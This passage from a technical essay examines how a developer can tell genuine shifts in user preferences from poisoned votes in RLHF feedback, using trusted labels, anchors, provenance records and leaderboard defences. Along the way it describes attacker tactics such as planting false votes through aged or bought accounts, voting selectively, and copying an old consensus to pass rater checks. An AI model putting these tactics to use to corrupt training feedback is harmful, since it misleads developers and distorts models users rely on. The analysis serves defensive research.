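The 4-point row matters because honest change and false votes may each account for part of the rise. With 613 labels in each period, the difference has a margin of error of about 5.6 points, so an observed shift of four points would be compatible with honest change explaining none of the rise or all of it.

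With an 80% chance of detection, the test misses a real eight-point rise in honest preferences one time in five, but it reports a rise only 2.5% of the time when honest preferences have not moved. A developer who treated every miss as poisoning would therefore discard honest votes in one out of five real rises. Raising the chance of detection to 95% takes about 1,015 labels per period. The differential shift test, which compares movement in trusted and untrusted feedback, starts from these same sample sizes.

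The developer has to collect the earlier labels before anyone notices a problem, because it can't go back and ask people what they preferred last month. With 2,000 trusted labels from before the rise, it needs about 360 afterwards. A larger archive lowers that number, but only to about 307 even when the baseline is essentially exact. The old untrusted feed can't serve as this baseline, because an attacker may already have been distorting it.

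The calculation also assumes that votes are independent. If 61 people each cast ten votes, the total is about right, but the sample contains less information because one person's votes tend to resemble each other. If the correlation between votes by the same person is 0.1, a sample with ten votes per person needs almost twice as many labels.

**Asking the same people again** can sharply reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose each person judges the same pair of answers before and after the rise. Most of the variation between people and between pairs cancels, and only those who change their choice add noise. If 10% switch to the shorter answer and 2% switch to the longer one, the net shift is eight percentage points and the variance of an individual change is 0.12 − 0.08² = 0.1136. Dividing this by (κ/2.80)², as in Chen, Guo and Li's formula for paired designs, gives about 140 repeated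 comparisons.

McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes/no answers, has a slightly different sample-size formula that gives 145. In simulations, *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* found that the mid-p version of the test needed at most three more pairs than the ordinary large-sample version, while the exact conditional version had considerably less power.

The saving depends on how consistent people are. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 32% of repeated choices changed after three days. For the same net shift of eight points, the requirement grows as follows:

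| Answers that change | To shorter / to longer | Repeated comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 8% / 0% | 90 |
| 12% | 10% / 2% | 140 |
| 20% | 14% / 6% | 237 |
| 32% | 20% / 12% | 385 |
| 50% | 29% / 21% | 605 |

At 50%, the second answer is close to random regardless of the first, so pairing gains nothing. Very consistent raters can also mislead if they remember their first answer and repeat it out of habit. A returning panel will miss drift caused by new people joining the user base, since it includes none of them.

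### When the untrusted feed still helps

With 613 trusted labels in hand, a developer may wonder whether the other 20,000 votes are worth using to estimate what people prefer now. Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025), in *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates*, study data in which each sample has its own known probability of corruption. For bounded data, such as votes coded 0 and 1, they prove that the smallest achievable squared error in the worst case is, up to constant factors,

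min over t of 1/N(t) + t²,

where N(t) is the number of samples whose corruption rate is at most t. A simple estimator achieves this by choosing a cut-off t, discarding everything dirtier and averaging the rest. A higher cut-off keeps more samples, which reduces random error, but it also lets an attacker pull the average by an amount proportional to t.

The developer has two cut-offs to compare. Using only the trusted labels gives 1/613. Including a feed with contamination rate ε gives 1/20,613 + ε², which is smaller only if ε is below about 4%. In the running example, a direct calculation with the constants included gives the same figure. The 613 trusted votes have a standard error of two percentage points, and false votes that all favour brevity move an evenly split share by ε/2, which is also two points when ε is 4%.

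A feed known to be 99% clean would therefore reduce the typical error from 2 points to about 0.6. A feed with 16% false votes could be off by 8 points, which is as large as the shift in question. The more trusted labels the developer has, the cleaner the feed must be to improve the estimate. The break-even contamination rate is about 1/√n for n trusted labels, so it is 10% with 100 labels and 2% with about 2,450.

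Giving a dirty feed a small weight instead of dropping it makes little difference here. At 16% contamination, the best fixed weight is about 6%, which lowers the worst-case squared error by about 6%. Chaudhuri and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for finding such weights, but it cannot improve on a simple cut-off by more than a constant factor.

Knowing ε is the harder requirement. The theory relies on an upper bound on each sample's corruption rate that is correct to within a constant factor. One suggested source for this bound is past performance, but an attacker may have just bought into a feed that was clean for a year.

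A developer can use the feed without knowing ε if trusted people re-judge a random sample of its pairs. The developer averages the untrusted votes over the whole feed, then adds the average difference between trusted and untrusted votes on the re-judged pairs. This method, called prediction-powered inference, removes whatever bias the feed has. This is consistent with the 4% limit because the developer can measure the corruption directly on the re-judged pairs, whereas in Chaudhuri and colleagues' model the clean and dirty samples have no items in common.

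The method usually reduces the number of trusted labels needed only modestly. Chen, Guo and Li show that a tuned version reduces it by a fraction of roughly R², the squared correlation between untrusted and trusted labels. If a trusted person and an honest user agree on 70% of pairs, and each picks the shorter answer half the time, the correlation is 0.4 and the reduction is 16%, from 613 labels to 515. If 16% of the feed then consists of votes that always favor the shorter answer, the correlation falls to 0.34 and the reduction to about 12%.

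Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that, for yes/no scores, no unbiased method that treats the source of the labels as a black box can beat this limit. They focus mainly on language models that judge other models, but the proof also covers crowdworkers.

Very poor labels can even make the estimate worse, because the developer has to use some of the trusted labels to learn how much to rely on the untrusted ones. For normally distributed data with n trusted labels, *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) puts the break-even correlation at 1/√(n − 2), or about 0.04 when n is 613. Votes are not normally distributed, so this is only a guide, but most feeds with any honest majority should exceed it.

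An attacker can reduce the number of trusted labels saved but can't bias the result, as long as they don't know which pairs the trusted people will judge. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), a study of automated labels for online conversations, proves this for a closely related method, even when the labeller knows the trusted answers and tries to mislead. If the list of pairs leaked, an attacker could vote honestly on those pairs and falsely on all the others, and the correction would be near zero.

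Training a reward model is a bigger task than estimating one share. In *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) kept 5% of three preference datasets clean and flipped labels in the rest. They used the clean part to estimate how likely each noisy label was to be wrong. Their reward model predicted clean test labels better than one trained the ordinary way, with R² rising from 0.383 to 0.483 on UltraFeedback and from 0.652 to 0.803 on PKU-SafeRLHF. The gains levelled off at about 60% of the available clean data. For a feed of 20,000 comparisons, 5% would be 1,000 trusted labels.

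Clean labels alone were not enough, though. On the third dataset, HelpSteer, seven of the eight older methods that used clean labels did worse than the best method that used none. The flipped labels were also simulated noise, without an attacker, and the clean and noisy labels were based on the same fixed preferences. The experiments therefore support using a small trusted set to correct for noise, but they provide little evidence about how many trusted labels a developer needs when preferences may have changed.

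The theory is still incomplete for problems with many dimensions. Chaudhuri and colleagues' upper and lower bounds for multivariate normal data differ by a factor of √d, where d is the number of dimensions. Their upper bound also grows with d in the semi-verified setting, even though Charikar and colleagues had already shown that it doesn't have to.

Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, make progress on a different weakness. Earlier methods produced a short list of candidates, but when few of the data were honest even the best candidate could be more than a standard deviation from the truth, and trusted points can't rescue a list with no good answer in it. The new result allows a longer list, which contains a candidate within any chosen distance of the true average. Its length L satisfies

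log L ≈ log²(1/α) / error²,

up to constants, and does not depend on d. They also prove that no method can do with a substantially shorter list. Picking the right candidate then takes about log L / error² trusted points, so the total grows as 1/error⁴. The popular summary that log L verified points suffice leaves out this cost of accuracy.

Averaging trusted points alone takes about d/error² of them, so untrusted data reduce the number needed only when d is larger than log²(1/α)/error². If a quarter of the data is honest and the target error is 0.1 standard deviations, d must be more than about 190 dimensions, ignoring constants. A single share, such as the 58%, has one dimension. Reward models have many more, but the theorem covers only normal distributions with a known, identical spread in every direction, and its algorithm needs an untrusted dataset that grows exponentially with L. Chen,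 Compton and colleagues say the best possible trade-off between trusted and untrusted data is an open question, even for the normal distribution.

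## Choosing trusted labels and keeping them current

The sample sizes above are useful only if the trusted labels reflect what users want now. No answer key exists for preferences, such as whether the shorter of two good answers is better, so "trusted" could mean that the raters answered honestly, that they resemble the users, that each would give the same answer again, or that they are the people entitled to decide. A panel can easily meet one of these standards without meeting the others.

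### What makes a preference label trustworthy

Honesty is the easiest property of trusted labels to secure. In *FLTrust*, Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020) suggest that a company ask its own employees to create and label a small clean dataset. Employees have little reason to sabotage the product. But they are probably more technical than its users, and heavy use of the assistant may have changed their tastes, so six hundred honest votes from them could still give a poor estimate of what users want.

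How much this matters depends on whose judgment the labels are supposed to capture. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. They can extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for. They can supply evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they can have authority, as a representative group whose decisions bind the designers even when the designers disagree.

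Testing annotators against the designers' own labels makes sense if their job is to extend the designers' judgment. If they are there to represent the public, the same test removes people for disagreeing with the designers. Requiring annotators to agree with each other is no better, because a representative group should disagree about many things. Coyne finds both approaches in practice. In its 2022 InstructGPT project, OpenAI openly aimed at its researchers' preferences and used 75% agreement with them as a soft cut-off for annotators. In a project the same year, Anthropic let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement.

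Coyne regards tone as a matter of style that designers may reasonably decide themselves, and length seems similar. A developer who agrees can set a house style and ignore changes in users' preferences. But a developer who wants to know whether those preferences have changed needs evidence about a population, so the panel should be representative and its results reported as percentages instead of a majority verdict.

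A panel that doesn't match the user base can mismeasure a shift even if every vote is honest. Suppose half the users are on phones, and their preference for the shorter answer rises from 50% to 66% while everyone else stays at 50%. The overall share then rises to 58%. In a panel where only 20% of members use phones, the share rises to 53.2%, and the developer would look for an attacker to explain the other 4.8 points. Giving phone users' votes more weight fixes this if the developer knows that phone use is the trait that matters. The weighting also reduces precision, so an estimate from 613 panel members would be about as precise as one from 390 representative members.

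Choosing people who give stable answers creates a different bias. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found that the same person's ratings of near-identical items differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in 20% of 683 pairs from the PRISM dataset and 36% of 673 pairs from PluriHarms. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In 44 of the PRISM cases, the two exchanges were identical. Of these, Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 as "non-attitudes", answers from people with no real opinion, and 14 as preferences that people had constructed on the spot.

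Such votes may well carry little information, but removing the people who cast them changes the result. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the rest did, and filtering out the inconsistent ones flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of that gap may come from the scale, since someone who rates most prompts near 100 has little room to differ by 15 points. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether the filtering would produce a better reward model. They also found that demographic and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, so a developer couldn't restore the balance by reweighting on those traits.

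When measuring a shift, it is safer to keep the inconsistent raters and use their repeat answers to estimate the noise. If the developer filters them out, the same rule has to apply before and after the shift. The bias from a constant rule mostly cancels out of the difference, but a rule introduced in the week the feed changed could itself create a shift.

### How an old anchor makes honest raters look corrupt

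Suppose a developer built an anchor of 100 pairs last spring, labelled each with the answer that a majority of trusted people chose, and now tests raters by how often they match it. The majority preference has since flipped on 20 of the pairs. An honest rater who agrees with the current majority 90% of the time matches the anchor on 72 of the 80 unchanged pairs. The same rater matches it on only 2 of the 20 flipped pairs, where matching the anchor means disagreeing with the current majority. An attacker who copies the old consensus, with the same 10% rate of slips, matches the anchor 90% of the time on both kinds of pair.

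| | Matches on 80 unchanged pairs | Matches on 20 flipped pairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest rater | 72 | 2 | 74% |
| Attacker copying the old consensus | 72 | 18 | 90% |

A cut-off of 80% rejects the honest rater and accepts the attacker. A cut-off of 70% accepts both, and no cut-off accepts the honest rater and rejects the attacker. An attacker might vote this way to hide a real change, or to pass the check before voting falsely on other pairs.

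If a rater matches current preferences with probability a, and a share f of the anchor has flipped, the rater matches the anchor with probability a − f(2a − 1). For a = 0.9, this falls below 80% once f passes 12.5%. If 1% of pairs flip each week, the average honest rater starts to fail after about three months. A longer test wrongly rejects more honest raters. About 11% would pass by luck with 50 pairs, and fewer than 1% with 200. The attacker passes at least 99% of the time in both cases.

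The mistake is also hard to notice, because once the developer removes the raters who share the new preference, the remaining votes agree better with the anchor and make it look sound.

When preferences shift, the majority label flips first on pairs where opinion is close. If support for the shorter answer rises by eight percentage points on every pair, the majority changes only where that support stood between 42% and 50%. An anchor made of pairs with lopsided majorities would therefore remain a valid test of raters for longer, but its labels would not show the drift. This is one reason to keep the planted questions that test raters separate from the labels that track preferences.

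### Methods that filter by a clean set

Several defences against poisoned data use a clean set similarly. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) proposed rejecting any training example that makes the model noticeably worse. To test an email, the defence trains the SpamBayes filter on 20 messages, with and without that email, and counts the mistakes on 50 validation messages, averaging over five random samples. It caught every email in a "dictionary attack", which fills spam with ordinary words so that the filter learns to block legitimate mail. It flagged none of 120 ordinary spam messages.

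The defence could not detect attacks aimed at a single future email, because the harm did not show up on past mail. It would also mistake some honest new examples for attacks, since an example can be right about next month's mail and still increase mistakes on last month's.

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, apply similar logic to preference votes. An influence function estimates how giving one training example slightly more weight would change the error on a validation set, without retraining the model. They flipped 6.56% of the labels in a set of 15,000 comparisons to favour longer answers. Their validation set contained comparisons where people had chosen a concise, helpful answer. The influence-based detector separated flipped votes from the rest with an area under the ROC curve of 0.80, and it worked well with only 50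 validation examples. In the original data, human checkers judged 47 of the 100 most suspicious votes to be wrong, compared with 13 of 100 random ones.

The choice of validation set determines what the detector treats as a bias. Min and colleagues recommend choosing it deliberately, for example by using concise answers to find votes that favor length. By the same logic, an old validation set in which people mostly chose longer answers would lead the detector to flag votes for brevity, whether or not they were honest. When the validation set came from another dataset, the detector's area under the curve fell to 0.62, although that mismatch was in source, not age. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) suggests that training data that disagree surprisingly with validation data are the most likely to be harmful, but a genuine change in taste would produce the same kind of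 disagreement.

Other methods keep the suspicious votes and correct for them. In *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018) estimate the probability that an example whose true label is i carries the label j, for every pair of labels. To do this, they train a classifier on the untrusted labels and average its predictions over the trusted examples with label i. They then train a second classifier that uses these probabilities to allow for the corruption. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, with 5% of the labels trusted, this cut the average error across eleven levels of label flipping from 53.3% to 6.6%.

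The method assumes that trusted and untrusted examples share one true distribution, and an old anchor breaks this assumption. Suppose the anchor labels half its pairs "longer" and half "shorter", and 40% of the "longer" pairs have since flipped, which is again 20% of the anchor. If honest raters follow the current majority 90% of the time, the estimated chance that a true "longer" becomes a vote for "shorter" is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.42, although the real error rate is 0.10. When today's votes on a pair split evenly, the correction solves 0.5 = 0.9s + 0.42(1 − s), where s is the share of people who prefer the shorter answer, and estimates s at only 17%.

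Pan and colleagues' CleanRM replaces the single table with separate error rates for each item, chosen so that the corrected votes resemble the clean labels on similar items. It achieved a higher R² than Hendrycks and colleagues' method on all three datasets, but it still treats all disagreement with the clean labels as noise, even if those labels are out of date.

### How much the size and make-up of the clean set matter

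The best evidence on this comes from federated learning. In each round of FLTrust, a server computes a model update from its own trusted data and compares it with every participant's update. A participant's trust score is the cosine similarity between its update and the server's, or zero if the cosine is negative. The server rescales each participant's update to the length of its own, then averages the rescaled updates, weighted by trust score.

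Cao and colleagues found that 100 trusted examples were enough, and that increasing the number to 500 helped only slightly. The make-up of the set mattered much more. They drew a growing share of the trusted images from a single class and measured the test error on handwritten digits, with 20 malicious participants out of 100 in the attacked runs:

| Share of trusted images from one class | Error with no attack | Error under an attack tailored to FLTrust |
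|---|---|---|
| 10% (balanced) | 5% | 6% |
| 40% | 6% | 8% |
| 60% | 8% | 13% |
| 80% | 11% | 90% |
| 100% | 80% | 90% |

In the bottom row, the defence ruins the model even without an attacker. Cao and colleagues tested only trusted sets whose labels were all correct, but an outdated anchor also contains wrong labels. On pairs where preferences have flipped, honest participants' updates would tend to point away from the server's, which would lower those participants' trust scores.

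Newer work also finds that the size of the trusted dataset matters little. In *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization* (2026), with 60% of participants malicious, accuracy reached 89.4% with 100 trusted images and 91.3% with 1,500. Training on the 1,500 images alone reached 60.9%. Moderate changes in the trusted images' appearance also did little damage. But *FL-OA* (2026) points out that when trusted data differ from participants' data, the server's update also diverges from honest updates, which makes malicious ones harder to detect.

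Some recent methods are designed to reduce this mismatch. *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2026) keeps the part of each update that agrees with the trusted direction, instead of scaling the whole update by a trust score. Even with a skewed trusted set, it outperformed FLTrust using an unbiased one. *FoggyTrust* (Rassou and Gonzalez, 2026) assigns trust within local groups before combining the groups' results. The equivalent for a preference feed might be separate anchors for phone and desktop users.

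These repairs help when the trusted set covers the wrong mix of cases, but they don't correct a label that has become wrong. When preferences have changed, the new information in an honest update is in the part that conflicts with the old anchor, so keeping only what agrees with the anchor would tend to discard that information.

Comparing participants with one another avoids the need for a clean set but rejects some honest updates. The screening method in *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening for Robust Semi-Decentralized Federated Learning under Label-Flipping Attacks* (2026) kept 90% of honest updates when participants' data varied moderately and 77% when they varied a lot. The honest updates it rejected came from atypical participants, and early adopters of a new preference would be atypical.

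The clean set must also stay clean. *SAGE* (2026) cites earlier tests of five defences that rely on a clean set, in which performance collapsed when less than 1% of the set was poisoned. In an anchor of 613 labels, 1% is about six labels. Each refresh gives an attacker another chance to insert poisoned labels, so the developer has to vet every new batch. *SAGE* instead uses a small verified set that contains both clean and poisoned examples, labelled as such. A preference anchor could similarly include verified examples of honest change, so that a learner can compare a new vote with those as well as with poisoned examples.

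### How often to refresh the anchor

Suppose a developer collects r trusted labels a week and estimates today's preference by averaging those from the last W weeks. If the true share moves steadily by v a week, the labels are on average W/2 weeks old, so the estimate lags by vW/2. Random error adds a variance of about 0.25/(rW). The expected squared error is therefore

(vW/2)² + 0.25/(rW).

A longer window reduces the random error but increases the lag. The best window is where the derivative with respect to W is zero, which gives v²W/2 = 0.25/(rW²), and therefore

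W³ = 0.5/(rv²).

With a drift of half a percentage point a week (v = 0.005) and 100 labels a week, W³ is 200 and W is about six weeks. The average then lags by about 1.5 points and has a standard error of 2.1 points, for a typical error of 2.5 points overall. Faster drift calls for a shorter window and leaves a larger error:

| Drift per week | Best window at 100 labels a week | Labels in the window | Typical error |
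|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 17.1 weeks | 1,710 | 1.5 points |
| 0.25 points | 9.3 weeks | 928 | 2.0 points |
| 0.5 points | 5.8 weeks | 585 | 2.5 points |
| 1 point | 3.7 weeks | 368 | 3.2 points |
| 2 points | 2.3 weeks | 232 | 4.0 points |

Halving the typical error takes eight times as many labels a week when preferences drift, compared with four times as many labels when they stay fixed.

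The developer has to estimate v from trusted labels too, because an attacker can create or hide drift in the feed. A rough guess is good enough. A developer who assumes v is half a point a week when it is actually one point has a typical error of 3.6 points instead of 3.2.

A sudden change in preferences is a bigger risk than a gradual one. If preferences jumped by eight points overnight, the six-week average of trusted labels would move by only about 1.4 points in the first week. The untrusted feed would show the whole rise at once, and the gap would look like poisoning. After a sudden move in the feed, the developer should compare the average of the trusted labels collected since the move with the average from before it. At 100 trusted labels a week, collecting the 613 needed to detect an eight-point shift takes just over six weeks.

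### Rotating panels and repeated pairs

The developer must also decide who supplies the new labels. Asking the same people each time requires the fewest labels, as the paired calculation showed, but a fixed panel misses new users, and its members may get used to the task. Official surveys often compromise by replacing part of the panel each time. The US Current Population Survey, the source of the country's unemployment rate, has long interviewed each household for four months, paused for eight, and then interviewed it for four more. By design, three-quarters of the sample carries over from one month to the next, and half from one year to the next. Statisticians have found that households answer somewhat differently in their first interview than in later ones, so taking part can affect the answers.

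With 100 trusted labels a week, a developer might take 50 from people who judged the same pair six weeks earlier and 50 from new recruits. The returning raters show whether individuals have changed their minds. If the share preferring a given response differs between the two groups in the same week, the user base may have changed, or taking part earlier may have affected the returning raters. Over six weeks, each group provides 300 labels, which is enough to detect a gap of about 11 percentage points 80% of the time. Smaller gaps would be missed more often.

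The pairs need partial replacement too. Answers from last year's model may no longer resemble the ones users see, but if every pair changes at once, the developer can't separate a change in taste from a change in the pairs. Exam boards face a similar problem when they compare students who sat different tests in different years. They often put some of the same questions in both tests and use them to place the scores on one scale. Suppose support for the shorter answer rises by three points on repeated pairs, but by eight points between one batch of fresh pairs and the next. The other five points probably come from the answers, for example because the longer ones now contain more padding.

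Testing specialists also look for item parameter drift, where a question becomes easier or harder relative to the others, perhaps because it leaked or schools began to teach the topic. They adjust for the overall difference between the two years' results, look for shared questions that still stand out, and may drop those from the comparison. In a preference anchor, a pair might stand out because one of its answers is now factually out of date, and dropping that pair makes sense. But dropping every pair whose labels changed would be a mistake, because those pairs may be the evidence that preferences have changed.

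A similar comparison between groups of people, called differential item functioning, can find raters who understand the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend it because consistency checks miss this problem. A rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative", for example, can give perfectly stable answers.

Relabelling can take few labels when disagreement with the anchor is concentrated in a few pairs. In the 100-pair example, honest raters contradict the anchor on 90% of the flipped pairs and 10% of the others, so the 20 flipped pairs are easy to spot. An attacker could produce the same pattern, so trusted people have to judge those pairs again. If each of them matches the current majority 90% of the time, a majority vote among five gets a pair right 99% of the time. Relabelling all 20 pairs this way takes 100 labels, or one week's supply. Pairs on which opinion is nearly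 even would take hundreds of votes each, so the developer can instead record how opinion splits as a percentage and stop using those pairs to grade raters.

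## Recording who gave the feedback and where it came from

Trusted labels are scarce, but a developer can also learn more from untrusted votes by recording their provenance. World A, where people's tastes changed, and World B, where an attacker votes for brevity, can produce the same votes. But those votes may come from different accounts, and a developer who records which account cast each vote can look for that difference.

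### What to record

| Field | What it can reveal about the rise to 58% |
|---|---|
| Persistent rater ID | Whether people who voted before the rise now answer differently, and whether a few accounts cast most of the extra votes |
| Account age | Whether the extra votes come mainly from accounts that people opened just before the rise |
| Channel (app, website, paid vendor) | Whether the share rose everywhere or only in one place |
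| Task assignment | Whether raters now see different pairs or instructions, or do other work beforehand |
| Author of the prompt | Whether a few accounts choose the questions that everybody else's votes get averaged with |
| Skipped comparisons | Whether an account looks at many pairs and votes on only a few |
| Later edits | Whether anyone changed a vote after the rater cast it |

The record of edits matters most against an attacker with access to the stored data. Such an attacker can produce the whole rise by flipping 1,600 stored votes, without changing any rater ID, account age or channel. A developer can catch this by comparing the dataset with the original votes, as long as those are kept where the attacker can't reach them.

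Skipped comparisons are worth recording because they can leave far more evidence of an attack than votes do. On public leaderboards, visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the better one. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, simulated an attacker who votes only when a favoured model appears and skips the other comparisons. Lifting the second-ranked model to first place took about 700 votes but 45,000 prompts. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, recommend that leaderboards stop people from viewing many comparisons without voting.

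Fleisig and colleagues also describe manipulation in which every vote is sincere. The manipulators choose prompts that suit their favourite model and then vote for the better answer. In the running example, a group could submit thousands of simple factual questions, for which almost everyone prefers a short reply. Checking the votes would not reveal the manipulation. The developer can spot such a cluster of prompts more easily by knowing who wrote each one, and can limit its effect by giving each type of prompt a fixed weight.

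All of these records put privacy at risk. A persistent ID links every question a person asked to every answer they preferred, and the questions alone may identify someone. Arena, which runs a widely used leaderboard formerly called Chatbot Arena, removes personal data before sharing anything. Arena's *FAQ* lists prompt text, voting outcomes and model pairings as the data available to researchers. Its policy page, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), says anyone can audit the leaderboard with the public data. Outsiders can recompute the scores, but with only those three fields they couldn't check whether returning voters had changed their minds.

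A developer can reduce the privacy risk by replacing account names with random codes, storing the key to those codes separately, and recording the month an account opened instead of the exact date. Comparing returning raters with new ones requires knowing whether two votes came from the same account, but not whose account it is.

Requiring people to log in can also affect the feedback. Huang and colleagues warn that people may behave differently once they are no longer anonymous. If a developer introduces a login in the week the share rises, the login is another possible cause of the rise.

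### Separating returning raters from new ones

With persistent IDs, a developer can divide any shift into a change among returning raters and a change in who is voting. Let r₀ and r₁ be the shares of returning raters' votes that favour the shorter answer before and after the rise. Newcomers supply a fraction e of the later votes and choose the shorter answer with frequency n. People who have since left supplied a fraction x of the earlier votes and chose it with frequency l. Then

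change in the overall share = (r₁ − r₀) + e(n − r₁) − x(l − r₀).

The first term is the change among returning raters. The other two capture changes in who the raters are, through how much newcomers differ from returning raters now and how much leavers differed from returning raters in the earlier period. Economists split an industry's productivity growth in much the same way, into growth within surviving firms and the effect of firms opening and closing.

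Several histories produce the same eight-point rise:

| What happened | Change within returning raters | Effect of newcomers | Effect of leavers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returning raters stay at 50%; new accounts that always choose the shorter answer supply 16% of votes | 0 | 8 points | 0 |
| Returning raters and newcomers all move to 58% | 8 points | 0 | 0 |
| Returning raters move to 54%; newcomers supply 16% of votes and choose the shorter answer 79% of the time | 4 points | 4 points | 0 |
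| Returning raters were at 58% all along; accounts that always chose the longer answer, with 13.8% of earlier votes, leave | 0 | 0 | 8 points |

The last row shows the attacker who held the share at 50% and then stopped. With rater IDs, the attacker's old accounts are still on record.

Returning raters may vote more or less often than they used to, which complicates the comparison. Suppose a tenth of their earlier votes came from people who always choose the shorter answer. If those people now cast 24% of returning raters' votes, the share of returning raters' votes going to the shorter answer rises from 50% to 58%, even though nobody has changed their mind. The developer can avoid this by giving each rater the same weight in both periods.

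Interpreting the result is harder than dealing with sampling error. If newcomers cast 16% of the votes, returning raters still cast 16,800 a week. If those votes are independent, the sampling error on a share of them is about 0.4 percentage points.

A rise that comes entirely from newcomers may be honest. An assistant that launches on a cheap phone could attract users who supply 40% of the votes and choose the shorter answer 70% of the time, which also brings the total to 58%. That rise is drift, so discarding their votes would be a mistake. New accounts that choose the shorter answer every time are more suspicious, although some people do always prefer it.

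**A rise within returning raters** may come from an attacker. An attacker can buy old accounts, take them over, or open accounts a year in advance and vote normally until the attack. If such accounts cast 16% of returning raters' votes and switch from an even split to always choosing the shorter answer, the share of returning raters' votes for shorter answers rises from 50% to 58%, and the formula attributes all eight points to people changing their minds.

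Looking at each account separately helps a little, because 16% of accounts jumping to 100% looks different from every account moving by eight points. But with ten votes per account in each period, the random error in one account's change is about 22 points, so the developer would need several weeks of votes to see the difference clearly. Honest change can also be concentrated in a few people. Preference changes caused by AI appear among returning raters too, and rater IDs alone can't distinguish them from drift.

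### When raters' working conditions change

Paid raters' work may also change how they answer. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that sustained strain, for example from reading about abuse or self-harm, changes which answers raters reward. They call this a rater state shift. They present it as a hypothesis and give a plan for testing it. They note that most public evidence of such strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and little from preference ranking.

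Their main prediction is that, in emotional support, strained raters will favour answers that validate a distressed person immediately and leave practical advice for later. They make no prediction about length, but tired raters who stop reading long answers would be a similar case.

In their simplest model, a fraction f of votes comes from raters in the altered state, which shifts those raters' preference by δ, so the overall share shifts by f × δ. Their illustrative values give shifts of one to three points. An eight-point shift would require, for example, half of all votes to come from raters whose preference had shifted by 16 points. That seems high for an ordinary week, but less so if a vendor has just doubled every rater's quota.

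Such a change would appear within returning raters, exactly as drift does. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe two ways it could arise, and each would leave different traces:

- Raters may carry strain over from another job, such as safety labelling. The change should then follow their assignment history, possibly with a delay.
- The preference work may itself contain distressing material. Answers should then shift within a session, and more so after a run of sensitive prompts.

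The hypothesis loses support if the answers stay stable after the analyst allows for topic, model version and changes to the instructions, or if the same rater answers similarly at the start and end of a session. The records needed for these checks are hard to get. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that preference datasets often include timestamps, only sometimes include reliable rater IDs, and often lack detailed logs of who received which tasks. A developer who controls the work can go further than an audit by randomly assigning half the raters to shorter shifts and comparing the two halves.

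Shared conditions also make the votes less informative, because raters who work for the same vendor under the same pressures may make the same mistakes. If raters come in clusters of n and their answers have a correlation of ρ within each cluster, the effective sample size falls by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ. With clusters of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 20.9, so 1,000 raters who each give one vote provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. Nobody has measured this correlation for RLHF raters.

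The same factor would raise the sampling error on a week of 20,000 comparisons from a third of a point to 1.6 points. An eight-point rise between two weeks would still stand out, but a three-point rise would not.

### False identities and how often defences catch them

If the rise comes from new accounts, the developer needs to know whether a different person is behind each one. Any open feedback channel can face this problem. Sarwar (2026), in *AI bots are now trying to sabotage public health policies*, reports that researchers found large-scale bot interference in a formal public health consultation, which they called the first documented case. The problem matters for AI developers too, because Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed in *LLM Hypnosis* that feedback from ordinary users can alter a model's behaviour.

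Public leaderboards are the best place to look for measured defences, because they collect the same kind of vote and manipulating them can pay. Huang and colleagues worked on defences with the developers of Chatbot Arena, who at the time knew of no actual attempts to manipulate their ranking. They judge a defence by how much it adds to the attacker's costs:

cost = (number of accounts × price per account) + (number of actions × price per action) + one-off preparation.

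Requiring logins makes each account more expensive for an attacker, especially if it needs a phone number, and capping votes per account means the attacker needs more accounts. To cast 3,200 false votes a week, an attacker needs 160 accounts if the cap is 20 votes per account, and 640 if the cap is five. Huang and colleagues suggest basing the cap on normal use, for example the median, but a cap at the median would limit the most active half of honest users and so change the composition of the feed. They also concede that a rich enough attacker could hire real people, which logins would not stop.

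A larger dataset gives only proportional protection against manipulation. Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of manipulations needed to move a model up the ranking grew roughly in line with the dataset's size.

**Tests on individual voters** look for accounts whose votes are unusual. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) compared each vote with past votes on the same pair of models. For every vote they calculated p, the share of past votes that scored at least as high, and added up −2 ln p over each user's votes. They checked the total at five random points in the user's first 100 votes and flagged the user if the total was improbably large.

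Chiang and colleagues tried this on 25 users they had picked by hand as anomalous, such as people who typed "hi" a hundred times, and 25 normal users. At the stricter of two settings, the test caught 13 of the 25 anomalous users, a detection rate of 52%, and wrongly flagged one normal user. They report a true positive rate of 90%, but that describes the flagged users, since 13 of the 14 flagged were anomalous. The anomalous users the test missed behaved abnormally only some of the time.

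Even a 4% false alarm rate is a problem when false accounts are rare. If 100 accounts out of 10,000 are false, the same rates would mean catching 52 of them and flagging 396 honest people. The 4% comes from a single user, so the true figure could be much lower or higher.

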